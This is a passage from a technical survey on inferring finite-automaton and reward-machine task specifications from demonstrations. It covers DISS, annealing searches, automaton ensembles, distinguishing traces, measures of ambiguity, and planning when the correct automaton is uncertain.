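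Changing a single transition can completely alter a DFA's behaviour, so the energy cannot be minimised by following a gradient. DISS instead guesses labels and passes them to a SAT-based learner like those described earlier.

1. The SAT-based learner lists the 20 smallest DFAs that fit the labels guessed so far. At the start there are none. DISS draws one of the 20, with smaller DFAs more likely.
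2. A planner works out how an expert would act if this DFA were the task. DISS compares this with the demonstrations and looks for places where the real expert did something surprising.
3. DISS draws a path that leaves the demonstration at such a place and reverses the label that the DFA gives it.
4. It adds this path to the labelled examples and returns to step 1.

DISS chooses which way to change a label by computing how the surprise would change if leaving the demonstration at each point became more or less valuable. If the DFA accepts a path that the expert passed up, marking that path as a failure makes the expert's choice easier to explain. If the expert took an action that could fail, marking one of the possible failures as a success makes the action look less reckless.

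In the paper's example, a robot slips into water, detours to a drying tile and then heads for a recharging tile. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, the detour would be unnecessary, since a direct path would also succeed. DISS therefore labels the direct path a failure. The true task, which requires the robot to dry off before recharging, is one of the simplest DFAs that fit this label.

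Some guesses will be wrong, so DISS embeds these steps in simulated annealing, a random walk that accepts changes for the worse less and less often. Every ten rounds, DISS also returns to one of the better sets of labels it has found.

The two experiments used the same grid and the same true task. In the first, DISS received two complete demonstrations and no other information about the task. Its best energy dropped sharply at about the fifteenth DFA, when DISS found that one kind of tile leads to permanent failure. In the second, it received one unfinished demonstration, along with the rules that the robot had to recharge and avoid lava. It needed fewer than six DFAs to find a probable one. In both experiments, DISS learned that the robot must dry off before recharging if it has been in the water.

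The paper compares DISS with a search that lists DFAs in order of size and with a version of DISS that picks the points of departure at random. DISS found low-energy DFAs after fewer tries than either, but the difference in total running time was smaller, at least in the first experiment.

| Experiment | DISS | Random points | Listing by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| two complete demonstrations | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
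| one unfinished demonstration | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

Planning took up most of this time. The results cover only one task and one layout, so they show that the idea can work but provide little evidence about larger problems.

DISS returns many DFAs with their energies, so a learner could weight them by e^(−energy) and treat the result as an approximate posterior. Visit frequencies would be unsuitable weights because the guided search and the resets distort them. The approximation omits any probable DFA that the search never reached. Since DISS considers only the 20 smallest DFAs at each step, it can miss a larger one that explains the demonstrations better.

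### Annealing over reward machines

Many tasks have more than two outcomes, so Topper and colleagues search for reward machines, with the number of states and the possible reward values known in advance. Lattice search was not practical for this because it requires checking which specifications imply which others. Millions of candidates make trillions of pairs, which Topper and colleagues say would take weeks or months to compare.

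Their prior favours simple machines. Each transition has probability 3/4 of giving no reward and 3/5 of leading back to its own state, with the remaining probability in each case spread evenly over the other options. They use the Boltzmann likelihood with α = 50.

The search again uses simulated annealing. Early versions changed one entry of the machine at a time and got stuck, much like the random walks trapped on islands in the previous section. The final version changes each entry with a probability that starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/12 or 1/16. It repeats the search three times and keeps the machine with the highest score.

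Topper and colleagues tested three gridworlds. In the first, the robot has to recharge without entering lava and has to dry off if it gets wet. In the second, it has to bring coffee to an office without hitting decorations. The third has two coffee machines, and the stronger coffee earns a reward of 2 instead of 1.

| | Recharging | Coffee | Two kinds of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the machine | 3 | 3 | 4 |
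| Demonstrations | 1,000 of 25 steps | 100 of 100 steps | 300 of 100 steps |
| Machines tried per search | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Final temperature | 200 | 300 | 50 |
| Expert's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The learner could beat the expert because the expert sometimes made mistakes, while the learner planned optimally for the machine it had inferred. But these rewards were measured on the same grids as the demonstrations, so a wrong machine would score just as well if its errors only affected situations that never arise on those grids.

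The algorithm also maximises a modified version of the posterior. It divides the log likelihood by the temperature but leaves the prior unchanged, because otherwise the prior would hardly matter beside so much data. In the recharging task, this makes 25,000 recorded actions count for as much as 125. The algorithm therefore returns the machine at the peak of a distribution much flatter than the true posterior, and the output doesn't show whether other machines scored nearly as high.

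### Whether reward machines have an average

When rewards depend only on the current state, each candidate reward function is a list of numbers, and a learner can average them. Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 that planning for this average reward gives the smallest expected loss. Topper and colleagues instead looked for the most probable reward machine, because "it is not clear what it would mean to average" reward machines.

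They are right to warn against averaging transition tables. State numbers need not match across machines, and even if they do, the result can be wrong. Candidates 1 and 2 in the two-letter example differ only in where b leads from the accepting state. If each has probability 1/2, b leads to either state with equal probability in the averaged table, which then accepts abb with probability 1/4. The correct probability is 1/2, because candidate 1 accepts abb and candidate 2 rejects it. Using the averaged table is in effect choosing a new task at random every time b occurs, although there is only one task and the learner doesn't know which it is.

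Averaging predictions avoids both problems. The learner runs the whole trace through each candidate and averages the results, so it never has to match states between candidates. With reward machines, this gives an expected reward for each event after each history. These expected rewards form a reward machine whose state records the current state of every candidate. For a fixed policy, averaging the rewards before adding them up gives the same expected total as averaging the candidates' totals, so Ramachandran and Amir's argument still applies. A plan that is best for the average machine is also best on average over the posterior, as long as the robot learns nothing more about the task while carrying it out.

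The number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of candidates. Candidates 1 and 2 need only three combined states, but ten machines with four states each could need 4¹⁰, more than a million. A learner can limit the number by using only a few probable candidates.

Averaging policies is riskier. Suppose one candidate sends the robot left to the charger and another sends it right to the loading bay. If the robot picks a candidate at random at every step, it may go back and forth and reach neither. If it picks once per episode, it will complete one of the two plans, but this can still be worse than a single plan that works under both candidates. A planner can find such a plan only by considering the candidates together.

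Averaging is easy if all the candidates share the same structure. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022), a person designs the machine but leaves some numbers blank, such as the reward for opening a door. The learner fits a bell-shaped distribution over these numbers and trains the robot with the distribution's mean, which is also its peak. This worked on three puzzles with keys, doors and hidden objects, given ten demonstrations per task, and one demonstration was enough to reach a good score. On the two harder puzzles, however, the method failed unless the designer also constrained the numbers, for example by requiring some to be negative. The method also cannot detect a mistake in the machine's structure, because the posterior covers only the missing numbers.

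### What demonstrations cannot settle

Many of the DFAs that DISS found had exactly the same energy. They differed from the true task mainly in which traces they accepted after the robot had reached a certain tile. Given the layout and the limit of 15 steps, these differences had no effect on what the robot could usefully do, so the demonstrations contained no evidence about them. In a simpler case from the paper, a task forbids lava but the grid has none, so nobody can learn the rule by watching.

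Shehab and colleagues make the limit precise in their 2025 paper on partially observed policies. They call two reward machines policy-equivalent in an environment if the best policy for each gives the same action probabilities in every position after every history that can occur there. Demonstrations in that environment have the same likelihood under both machines, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities always equals the ratio of their priors. A learner can therefore identify at most the class of equivalent machines.

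Their SAT method searches for a machine in this class. If the expert behaves differently in the same position after two different histories, the machine must be in different states after those histories. The method turns each such pair of histories into a constraint and adds states until the solver finds a solution. A separate step then computes rewards that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. The solver can merge two histories into one state if the expert behaves identically after both, though it doesn't have to. This is why the three-state machine in the coloured-block example treats success and failure alike.

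Shehab and colleagues prove that the learner needs to know the policy only for histories no longer than the number of positions times the square of the maximum number of machine states. For a patrol of four rooms on a grid of 16 cells, this bound is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. In practice, six steps were enough, since the solver found only six solutions, all renumberings of the true machine. In a version with a hallway between the rooms, reaching all the machine's states takes longer histories, and the experiment used nine steps.

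The patrol example also used a non-stuttering assumption, under which immediately repeating an event that leads into a state changes nothing. This reduced the constraints from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 7 to 0.8 seconds. DISS similarly treats consecutive visits to tiles of the same colour as a single visit. These shortcuts rule out some tasks. Of the eight two-letter candidates, only 1, 2 and 5 are non-stuttering, and the task of visiting the charger exactly once is also excluded.

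The guarantee assumes that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities after every history up to the required length. Real demonstrations provide only estimates, and rare histories may never appear. Shehab and colleagues leave open how many demonstrations the method would need. A small difference in observed frequencies could be chance, but the SAT method would treat it as proof that two histories lead to different states. A likelihood handles this better because weak evidence shifts the probabilities only slightly. Shehab and colleagues' 2026 follow-up lets the learner request extensions of particular trajectories. This reduces the data needed, but the method still relies on the expert's behaviour alone.

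A different kind of episode can sometimes separate candidates that more demonstrations of the same kind cannot. Candidates 5 and 8 lead to the same behaviour whenever the number of visits is fixed, because the expert's choices then never affect the outcome. If the expert could decide when to stop, it would tend to stop after an odd number of visits under candidate 8, while any number above zero would do under candidate 5. Labelling a single two-symbol trace as passing or failing would also separate them, since any such trace passes under candidate 5 and fails under candidate 8.

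## Building an ensemble of automata

Listing every consistent automaton or sampling from a posterior becomes slow when the automata are large. Running a fast learner many times with some randomness takes less computation and still yields multiple candidates. All the automata it returns form an ensemble and vote on each new trace.

The fast learner usually merges states of the prefix tree until every remaining merge would put a success and a failure in the same state. Each merge rules out some later ones, so the order matters. In evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), the learner always makes the merge that joins the most states with matching labels. Rodney Price won a competition with this method (Lang and Pearlmutter, 1998).

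Four bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested such ensembles in 2025, using little computation. For example, Cupiał (2025), in *Ensemble techniques for (P)DFA learning*, tried 300 variants of the data for each of 100 problems in a total of 565 seconds on 20 processor threads.

### Where the variety comes from

The simplest source of variety is the choice of merges. *Ensemble Techniques for DFA Learning* (Kontos, 2025) ignores the evidence and draws each merge at random from all the consistent ones. *Adapting the EDSM Algorithm for Ensemble Learning* (Dumitru, 2025) keeps EDSM's scores but multiplies each by a random number between 1 − r and 1. With r = 0.1, only merges with nearly equal scores can change places, but with r = 0.7, a merge can beat one with three times its score. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) explains that AALpy, a Python library, accepts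 a user's own scoring function, which makes this easy to try.

Members can also learn from different data. Usually, each member gets a random subset of the traces. A member may then contradict a trace outside its subset, so if the labels are reliable, the learner has to check each member against the full set. Cupiał instead gives every member the same traces but reverses a different stretch of them for each member, and does the same to any new trace before the vote. This works for classifying finished episodes, but a robot in the middle of an episode can't use such a member, because the member would need to read events that haven't happened yet.

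Dumitru also tries boosting, which trains the members one after another. Whenever a member misclassifies a validation trace, boosting doubles the weight of the tree state where that trace ends, and merges involving that state score higher in the next run.

Finally, ensemble members can have different starting points. Kontos divides 100 members evenly among the possible first merges, then among the possible second merges, and so on. The results were close to those of fully random merging. An evolutionary learner such as Bongard and Lipson's starts from random automata.

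### Combining the votes

Let M_i(t) be 1 if member i accepts trace t and 0 if it rejects it, and let w_i be the member's weight. The vote share for t is

share(t) = Σ w_i M_i(t) / Σ w_i,

and the ensemble usually accepts t if the share is above one half. Kontos gives every member the same weight. Cupiał does too, but accepts a trace with only 45 to 49 percent of the votes, depending on the method.

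Every member built by state merging fits all the training traces, so weighting members by that fit has no effect. Dumitru therefore weights them by their accuracy on separate validation traces. This rarely changes the outcome of a vote if the members are similarly accurate. To overturn a vote of six to four, the four would need an average weight more than 1.5 times that of the six. Żytkowski (2025) argues in *Ensemble Techniques for PDFA Learning* that members should have equal weights when data are scarce, because a few validation traces aren't enough to distinguish members that generalise well from those that scored well by luck.

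Weighting by size can have the opposite problem. Under the penalty used earlier, which halves the weight for each extra bit of description, a 20-state DFA over two letters has about 6,200 times the weight of a 21-state one. A single smaller member would outvote all the others, and the ensemble would in effect return one automaton again.

### Whether ensembles predict better

*Learning Automata Teams* (García, Vázquez de Parga and colleagues, 2010) gave the idea a theoretical basis. It proved that, under certain conditions, a learner that merges states in any consistent order converges to the smallest DFA for the target language as the data grow. *Estudio de la Mezcla de Estados Determinista y No Determinista* (Alvarez Vargas, 2007) had proved convergence for nondeterministic merging as well. With enough data, all the members therefore become the same automaton, but neither result covers how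 a team performs before then. In experiments, the teams in the 2010 paper classified test traces better than the best earlier algorithms of this type.

Three of the Delft theses used problems from STAMINA, a competition in which the target automata model software systems. Kontos compared a vote of 100 randomly merged DFAs with a single EDSM model on 20 of them, using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50 percent. The ensemble won on 13 problems, but mainly where EDSM had failed. It won on only one of the seven problems where EDSM scored above 85 percent, and on 12 of the other 13. On those 12, it averaged 62 percent and EDSM averaged 51.

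Dumitru used all 100 problems and ten members per ensemble, and found no significant gain overall. The single DFA had a balanced accuracy of 60.2 percent, and the ensembles had 60.8 to 61.2 percent. On the half of the problems with the smallest share of successful traces, accuracy rose from 58.3 to about 60 percent. On the other half, accuracy hardly changed, but the ensembles recognised only 55 to 57 percent of the successes, compared with 63 percent for the single DFA.

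Cupiał's better method beat EDSM on 54 problems, tied on 7 and lost on 39. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. The result also slightly overstates the method's advantage, because Cupiał chose the voting threshold and the ensemble size on the same benchmark. Most of the advantage came from problems with alphabets of 20 or 50 symbols. With two-symbol alphabets, the ensemble won 7 times and lost 11.

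The evidence is stronger for probabilistic automata. Żytkowski randomised Alergia, a state-merging learner for such automata, and averaged the predictions of 20 learned automata. With small training sets, the ensemble had lower perplexity than a single model on all five test problems, and the single model's average perplexity was about 1.6 to 2.3 times the ensemble's. With larger training sets, the ensemble had lower perplexity on four of the five.

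None of the four theses compares an ensemble with its own best member, so they don't show whether voting is better than using that member alone. A fair test would select the member that does best on validation traces, then compare its results with the ensemble's vote on fresh traces.

### How size and variety matter

Voting works well when members make independent errors. If each member is wrong 40 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority vote is wrong 25 percent of the time with 11 members and about 2 percent of the time with 101. Real ensembles fall far short of this. If Dumitru's ten members were independent and each right about 60 percent of the time, their vote would be right about 73 percent of the time instead of the actual 61 percent.

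Cupiał's test of ensemble size was inconclusive because the average score went up and down as members were added. Żytkowski found clearer effects by comparing an ensemble of 200 members with one of 20 drawn at random and one of 20 chosen to differ as much as possible. The table shows how far each ensemble's perplexity was above the best score, averaged over ten training sets.

| Problem | All 200 | Random 20 | 20 chosen for variety |
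|---|---|---|---|
| Random automaton 1 | 9.7 | 14.9 | 13.2 |
| Random automaton 2 | 12.2 | 18.3 | 8.7 |
| Random automaton 3 | 95.1 | 113.9 | 57.8 |

The full ensemble beat the random 20 every time, and the varied 20 beat the full ensemble on the two harder problems. But results differed a lot between training sets, with standard deviations of more than half the averages. Choosing members for variety also favours those with extreme predictions, and Żytkowski saw perplexity rise sharply when one of these was badly wrong.

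In a test on software logs, variety among an ensemble's members mattered more than their number. After training on 200 normal logs, the models had to detect anomalies with at least 99.9 percent of alarms being real. A single model found 93 percent of the anomalies, an ordinary ensemble of 20 found 58 percent, and an ensemble of 20 chosen for variety found 98 percent. With 1,000 or more training logs, the ordinary ensemble also beat the single model.

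For plain DFAs, more disagreement did not reliably bring more accuracy. Dumitru's boosted members disagreed on 42 percent of test traces and the least randomised ones on 37 percent, but the two ensembles were about equally accurate. Kontos reports a close positive link between variety and accuracy among different ensembles on the same problem. Across problems, the link is reversed, with the randomly merged members disagreeing least on the six problems where their vote was most accurate, presumably because those problems were easier.

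### Why a vote share is not a probability

Unlike a posterior sampler, a randomised learner returns each automaton as often as its merges happen to lead there, however probable that automaton is.

Suppose a, ab and abb succeeded and aa failed, as in an earlier example. The learner builds a tree from the successes, uses the failure only to rule out merges, and picks at random among the merges that remain. It has five possible first merges, but every run ends in one of three automata.

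| Traces the automaton accepts | Share of runs | Accepts ba | Accepts aaa |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then any number of b's | 40% | no | no |
| traces without aa | 40% | yes | no |
| traces with no a in an even position | 20% | no | no |

The 40 percent vote share for ba reflects only how many merge sequences lead to each automaton. All three automata need three states as complete DFAs, so the size penalty would weight them equally and give ba 33 percent.

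The unanimous vote against aaa is more misleading. Candidates 3 and 7 of the original eight also fit all four traces, and both accept aaa. Each has only two states, so the size penalty makes it 91 times as probable as any member of the ensemble. More runs of the same learner would never produce either one. The tree's only transition on a leaves the start state, so a merged automaton can read two a's in a row only if the start state has merged with the state after a, and then it accepts aa. A learner that also puts the failed trace in the tree, as EDSM does, can merge that trace's end state with the start state and get an automaton that accepts aaa.

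Members also share their traces, so a wrong label or a route the robot never tried affects all of them. Even if they vote 100 to 0, their votes are not independent evidence. Żytkowski warns that an ensemble may reinforce biases in its data.

A learner can correct part of this by minimising every automaton in the ensemble, removing duplicates and weighting the rest by prior times likelihood. This gives a posterior over the automata it found, but any it missed still have zero probability.

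### Testing the vote shares

Vote shares can still be useful if they match how often traces succeed. A learner can check this calibration as follows.

1. Set aside some labelled traces before training, and make sure none of them also appears in the training set.
2. Compute the ensemble's vote share for each one.
3. Group the traces by share, for example 0 to 10 percent, 10 to 20 percent and so on.
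4. In each group, compare the average share with the fraction of traces that succeeded.
5. Check the unanimous votes separately, and count how many were wrong.

The last step catches false unanimity, in which all the members agree on a wrong answer. In one example from Kontos's results, a method forbade merges that earlier members had used, to increase variety, but its members still behaved almost identically. On the first problem, the average entropy of their votes was 0.007, on a scale where 0 means full agreement and 1 an even split. Even one dissenter among 100 members gives an entropy of 0.08, so at least 91 percent of the test traces got a unanimous vote. Yet the ensemble misclassified about a quarter of both the successes and the failures, so at least one unanimous vote in six was wrong.

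Fully random merging on the same problem gave an average entropy of 0.65, so the majority held at most 83 percent of the votes on average, but it was right about 95 percent of the time. This ensemble was therefore underconfident, while the other one, trained on the same traces, was far too confident.

If the vote shares are systematically off, the learner can replace each one with the success rate observed in its group. This works for an ensemble that is too cautious. But when nearly every vote is unanimous, the learner finds out only what fraction of the votes are wrong, not which ones.

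The test also needs enough traces of the right kind. Even if 100 unanimous votes are all correct, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent. If the held-out traces reflect the same habits as the training traces, they may never include one like aaa, on which the whole ensemble could be wrong.

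## Detecting ambiguity and telling whether it matters

A solver's list, a posterior sample and an ensemble each give the learner a set of automata, but the size of that set is a poor measure of how much is undecided. Some members differ only in how their states are numbered. Others differ on traces that can never occur, or in ways that don't change what the robot should do. The learner can remove these differences one kind at a time, starting with the easiest check.

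1. Drop unreachable states, number the rest in breadth-first order, and delete repeated tables.
2. Compare the remaining automata in pairs and keep one for each language.
3. For two automata with different languages, find a shortest distinguishing trace, which one accepts and the other rejects.
4. Check whether the environment can produce that trace, or any other trace that separates the two.
5. Check whether the difference changes the best policy.

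In a posterior sample, the learner should add the weight of each deleted automaton to the one it keeps.

In the two-letter example, the empty trace and b failed, while a, aa and ab succeeded. These five labelled traces are consistent with 108 three-state tables. Step 1 leaves 37 of them and step 2 leaves 23. Those 23 are candidate 1, which accepts every trace with at least one a, and its 22 three-state rivals.

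### Comparing two automata

To compare two automata, the learner explores their product automaton, which has a state for each pair of their states and updates both members of the pair on each symbol. The learner begins at the pair of start states and tries the shortest traces first. If it reaches a pair in which one state accepts and the other rejects, the trace that led there is a shortest distinguishing trace. If it explores every reachable pair without finding one like this, the two automata accept the same language.

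Suppose the rival to candidate 1 is the automaton that accepts exactly the traces that start with a. From its start state, it moves to an accepting state on a and to a rejecting state on b, and it never leaves either one. Both automata reject the empty trace. After a, both are in accepting states that they never leave, so no trace that starts with a separates them. After b, both reject, but candidate 1 is still in its start state and the rival is in its permanent rejecting state. If the next symbol is a, candidate 1 accepts and the rival still rejects. The trace ba therefore separates them, and no shorter trace does.

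Two automata with m and n states have at most m × n pairs of states to check. An older algorithm by Hopcroft and Karp usually checks far fewer, because it skips any pair whose equivalence would follow from pairs it has already matched. In *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages*, Almeida, Moreira and Reis (2009) describe its running time as almost linear in m + n, and add an early stop at the first pair with different verdicts. Minimising every automaton and comparing the tables also finds the duplicates, but it doesn't give a distinguishing trace.

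### How long a distinguishing trace can be

A shortest distinguishing trace for two DFAs with m and n states has at most mn − 1 symbols, because a shortest path never visits the same pair of states twice. *Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) gives the best possible bound, m + n − 2. For two ten-state DFAs, this is 18 symbols instead of 99.

Bordais and Neider give the full proof, which uses partition refinement. It pools the states of both automata, m + n in all, and sorts them into groups.

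- In round 0, the accepting states form one group and the rejecting states another.
- In each later round, split any group whose members go to different groups on the same symbol.

After round i, two states share a group exactly if no trace of up to i symbols leads one to accept and the other to reject. Every round that changes anything adds at least one group. There are two groups at the start and there can never be more than m + n, so at most m + n − 2 rounds can change anything. Once a round changes nothing, no later round will either. If the two start states ever separate, they do so by round m + n − 2, and a trace of that length or shorter tells them apart. (If every state has the same verdict, there is only one group and the languages are equal.)

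For candidate 1 and its rival, "starts with a", round 0 groups the three rejecting states. Round 1 splits off the rival's stuck state, because a leads from it to a rejecting state but from the two start states to accepting ones. Round 2 separates the start states, because b moves the rival to its stuck state but leaves candidate 1 in its start state. Reading the splits backwards gives the string ba.

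The bound here is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, so ba is one symbol shorter than the bound. Another rival, which accepts when the number of a's is not a multiple of three, reaches the bound, because the shortest trace that separates it from candidate 1 is aaa. Bordais and Neider show with a one-letter alphabet that the bound is tight for every m and n. In their construction with three states each, one automaton accepts only a, and the other accepts a, aaaa and so on, adding three a's each time. The shortest trace on which they disagree is aaaa, which has 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 symbols.

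Reward machines produce an output only when they read a symbol, so their first split takes one symbol instead of none, and the bound rises to m + n − 1.

### Whether the trace can occur

A trace that would distinguish two candidate automata may be impossible in the robot's surroundings. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a self-driving car that must stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and must not stop on priority roads. In a typical run, their algorithm learned a machine that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every sequence of events the car could produce. The car's policy was still optimal.

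To test this, the learner adds the environment to the product. It explores triples of a position and a state from each automaton, following only possible moves, and looks for a triple where the episode can end and the two verdicts differ. The search may have to go well beyond m + n − 2 symbols, because the environment may rule out the shorter distinguishing traces. With S positions there are at most S × m × n triples, so on a grid of 16 cells, the shortest trace that distinguishes candidate 1 from a three-state rival has at most 95 moves. Shehab and colleagues similarly run two reward machines in parallel to prove their bound of 256 steps for the patrol task.

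Suppose the robot's battery allows only two visits per episode. Then the only possible unlabeled traces are ba and bb, and the 23 languages fall into four groups.

| ba | bb | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | 16, including candidate 1 |
| fails | fails | 4, including "starts with a" |
| fails | succeeds | 2 |
| succeeds | succeeds | 1 |

### Whether it changes the best policy

If the robot can choose its first visit, it doesn't need to tell these four groups apart. All 23 languages accept the trace a, so it can go to the charger and stop. If other robots occupy the charger and it has to start at the loading bay, the choice of second visit matters. Going to the charger next is right under 17 languages and makes no difference under four, where the task has already failed, but the other two require a second visit to the loading bay.

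Two candidates can disagree about a trace that the robot will produce, and the same action can still be best under both. After b, the best action under candidate 1 is to go to the charger. Under "starts with a", the robot has already failed whatever it does next, so it loses nothing by going to the charger unless the trip is penalized.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the general principle that ambiguity is harmless for an application if any two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish give the same result there. The paper calls this the application's ambiguity tolerance. For planning, it is enough to learn a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Rewards for impossible transitions can then take any value, which is why step 4 is safe.

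Rewards can also differ on traces that occur all the time. In the coffee task with a discount of 0.9 per step, suppose one machine gives a reward of 1 only on delivery. A second gives 0.45 when the robot picks up the coffee, −0.05 for each later step it keeps carrying the coffee, and 0.5 on delivery. Discounted back to the pickup, every delivery is worth the same under both machines, and carrying the coffee forever is worth 0 under both. Potential shaping, a change of rewards that never affects which policies are best, turns the first machine into the second. A learner that sees only an expert's actions may be unable to rule out either machine, and it can use either one.

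To act, the learner only needs one policy that is optimal under every candidate, even if the candidates' full sets of optimal policies differ. It has to check all the candidates together rather than in pairs. If policies x and y are optimal for one candidate, y and z for a second, and x and z for a third, each pair shares an optimal policy but no policy is optimal for all three. The result holds only for the environment checked, so the learner has to repeat steps 4 and 5 if the robot moves to another building.

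### Measuring what is left

Three numbers describe the ambiguity that remains. The simplest is the number of distinct candidates after step 2. The second is the posterior entropy,

H = −Σ P(h | D) × log₂ P(h | D),

summed over the distinct candidates. It is 0 bits if one candidate has all the probability and log₂ N bits if N candidates are equally probable. The third is the vote split on a given trace, meaning the total probability of the candidates that accept it. Here are all three after the five traces, for two of the priors used earlier.

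| | Even over languages | Size penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct candidates | 23 | 23 |
| Posterior entropy | 4.5 bits | 1.6 bits |
| Probability that ba succeeds | 74% | 95% |
| Probability that aaa succeeds | 74% | 95% |
| Probability that bb succeeds | 13% | 3% |
| Probability that aaaa succeeds | 100% | 100% |

With the size penalty, the learner is about as uncertain as if it had three equally probable candidates, even though the count is still 23. Neither number depends on which differences matter. If the battery allows only two visits, the learner can compute the entropy over the four groups, which lowers it from 4.5 to 1.3 bits with the even prior. A vote split avoids this problem because it concerns a single trace, but one split provides little information about the others. For example, six languages reject ba and six reject aaa, so the splits are equal, but no language rejects both.

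The splits are also only as reliable as the prior, and an ensemble's splits need a calibration check before anyone treats them as probabilities.

### What to show a person

A question about a trace on which the candidates disagree is more useful to the robot's operator than a report that 23 automata fit or that 4.5 bits of entropy remain. The operator can answer "If the robot goes to the loading bay and then to the charger, has it done the job?" without knowing what an automaton is. A yes leaves 17 of the 23 candidates, and a no leaves the other six. It also helps to explain what the answer would settle, such as whether the robot must visit the charger first or may go there at any time.

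*FOREST* (2020) describes a tool that does this for regular expressions, which are text patterns equivalent in their basic form to finite automata. When two patterns for dates both fit the user's examples, the tool prompts the user to mark 32/08/1996 as valid or invalid, and either answer eliminates one pattern.

In *Symbolic Synthesis of Distinguishing Test Batches for Specification Narrowing*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) apply the idea to rules written in formal logic. They asked the language model GPT-5.2 to formalise the requirement that "a professor cannot teach colleagues", which leaves open who counts as a colleague. It returned nine formulas, six of which had different meanings. The formulas look alike and are hard to compare, but three small scenarios were enough to tell all six apart. For one scenario, an expert only has to decide whether a professor may teach a course to someone with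 whom they co-teach another course.

Telling all N candidates apart takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no questions, rounded up, and at most N − 1, so the 23 languages need between 5 and 22. In tests with 4 to 28 candidates, the fastest of Cunha and Macedo's four methods always took less than half a second to find a set of questions that separated all the candidates, though not always the smallest such set.

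When choosing a distinguishing trace to show, the learner should prefer one that can occur, even if it is not the shortest. People find it hard to judge impossible situations, and their answers about them would change nothing. If no distinguishing trace can occur, the learner can report that the candidates are equivalent in this environment.

### When all the candidates are wrong

The procedure looks for disagreement among the candidates, so it misses a mistake they all make. For example, all 23 languages accept aaaa. But suppose the robot has to visit the charger once or twice, and a third visit would deprive other robots of power. This task fits all five traces and rejects aaaa, but it isn't among the candidates because it needs four states, one more than the limit allows.

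Besides the size limit, another possible cause is that the symbols leave out an event that matters. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* explicitly requires that the recorded events contain enough information to determine the reward. If the robot must be carrying a parcel when it reaches the loading bay, and nobody records whether it is, no automaton over a and b describes the task. The candidates will still look correct as long as the robot happens to carry a parcel in every episode.

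The third cause is that the learner cut the list short. For example, it might keep only the first four of the original eight candidates, which all reject b.

In each case, the learner can detect the error when a new trace contradicts every candidate it holds. It can then narrow down the cause by adding the trace to the data and running the solver again.

| Cause | Solution with the same number of states | Solution with more states |
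|---|---|---|
| The list was cut short | yes | yes |
| The size limit was too low | no | yes |
| A missing event gave one trace both labels | no | no |

For example, if aaaa fails, no three-state automaton fits, but a four-state one does. Xu and colleagues build this response into their algorithm. In the short-list example, if b succeeds, the solver immediately finds one of the missing two-state candidates.

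A missing event is harder to recognise, because the last row of the table applies only if the same trace occurs twice with different labels. Until then, the solver can always explain a surprising failure by adding states, so the missing event looks like a size limit that is too low. An automaton that keeps growing as more traces arrive is the warning sign. Even when a trace occurs with both labels, one label may simply be wrong. If the robot can repeat the episode several times, random errors should stay rare, whereas a missing event will keep producing both results.

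A soft likelihood never eliminates a candidate, so the learner has to watch for labels to which it gave a low probability. If it assumes that 1 percent of labels are wrong, a label that contradicts a unanimous vote of the candidates has a predicted probability of 0.01. One such label in a hundred traces is normal, but three in ten traces suggest that the true automaton is not among the candidates.

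Before relying on a unanimous vote, the learner can have the solver look for a consistent automaton that disagrees. If the solver finds one of the same size, the list was incomplete. Otherwise the learner can raise the size limit and see how many extra states an automaton needs to disagree. For aaaa it needs only one, so that vote is weak evidence. Some larger automaton will always disagree, so the test measures how fragile an agreement is but can't prove it correct. The test also can't detect a missing event, which may stay hidden as long as the robot keeps to its usual routine.

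## Acting while the automaton is uncertain

When the best action differs between candidate automata, the robot has to act before it knows which candidate is right. It can plan with all of them at once by tracking each one's current state. It also needs a rule for weighing success under one candidate against failure under another.

### Tracking every candidate

With k candidates, the planner works with combined states of the form

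(s, q₁, q₂, …, q_k),

where s is the robot's position and q_i is the current state of candidate i. Each event moves every candidate to its next state. If the robot observes events without error, it always knows the combined state. It just doesn't know which q_i determines its reward.

The number of combined states is |S| × |Q₁| × … × |Q_k|, where |S| is the number of positions and |Q_i| is the number of states of candidate i. The eight two-state candidates have 2⁸ = 256 combinations of states, so a grid of 16 cells has 4,096 combined states.

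Most combinations never occur, because all the candidates read the same events. For example, if candidate 2 accepts, the last event was an a, so candidates 1, 5 and 6 accept too. A planner that starts from the start states and adds only the combinations it can reach finds 21 of the 256, 13 of them within three steps.

The planner can also merge combined states that lead to the same future rewards, and merge candidates that no trace possible in the environment would distinguish. If the candidates share parts, it can track the states of the parts. For example, for twenty formulas built from the same five ordering rules, it only has to track the states of those five rules. None of these steps changes the best plan. Dropping improbable candidates saves more computation, but it can discard the right one.

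If the robot sees rewards during the episode, they may rule out some candidates, so the combined state must also record which ones remain.

### What to optimise

V(π, h) is the expected total reward of policy π if candidate h is the task, and V*(h) is the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve under h. The regret of π under h is V*(h) − V(π, h).

| Criterion | The robot chooses the policy with | What speaks for it |
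|---|---|---|
| Most likely candidate | the highest V(π, h) for the most probable h | there is only one machine to track |
| Expected reward | the highest Σ P(h) V(π, h) | it does best on average, if the probabilities are right |
| Probability of success | the highest probability of satisfying the task | it suits tasks where success matters far more than cost |
| Worst case | the highest minimum of V(π, h) over h | it needs no probabilities and suits failures that nobody can undo |
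| Minimax regret | the lowest maximum regret over h | it needs no probabilities and isn't swayed by candidates under which every policy does badly |

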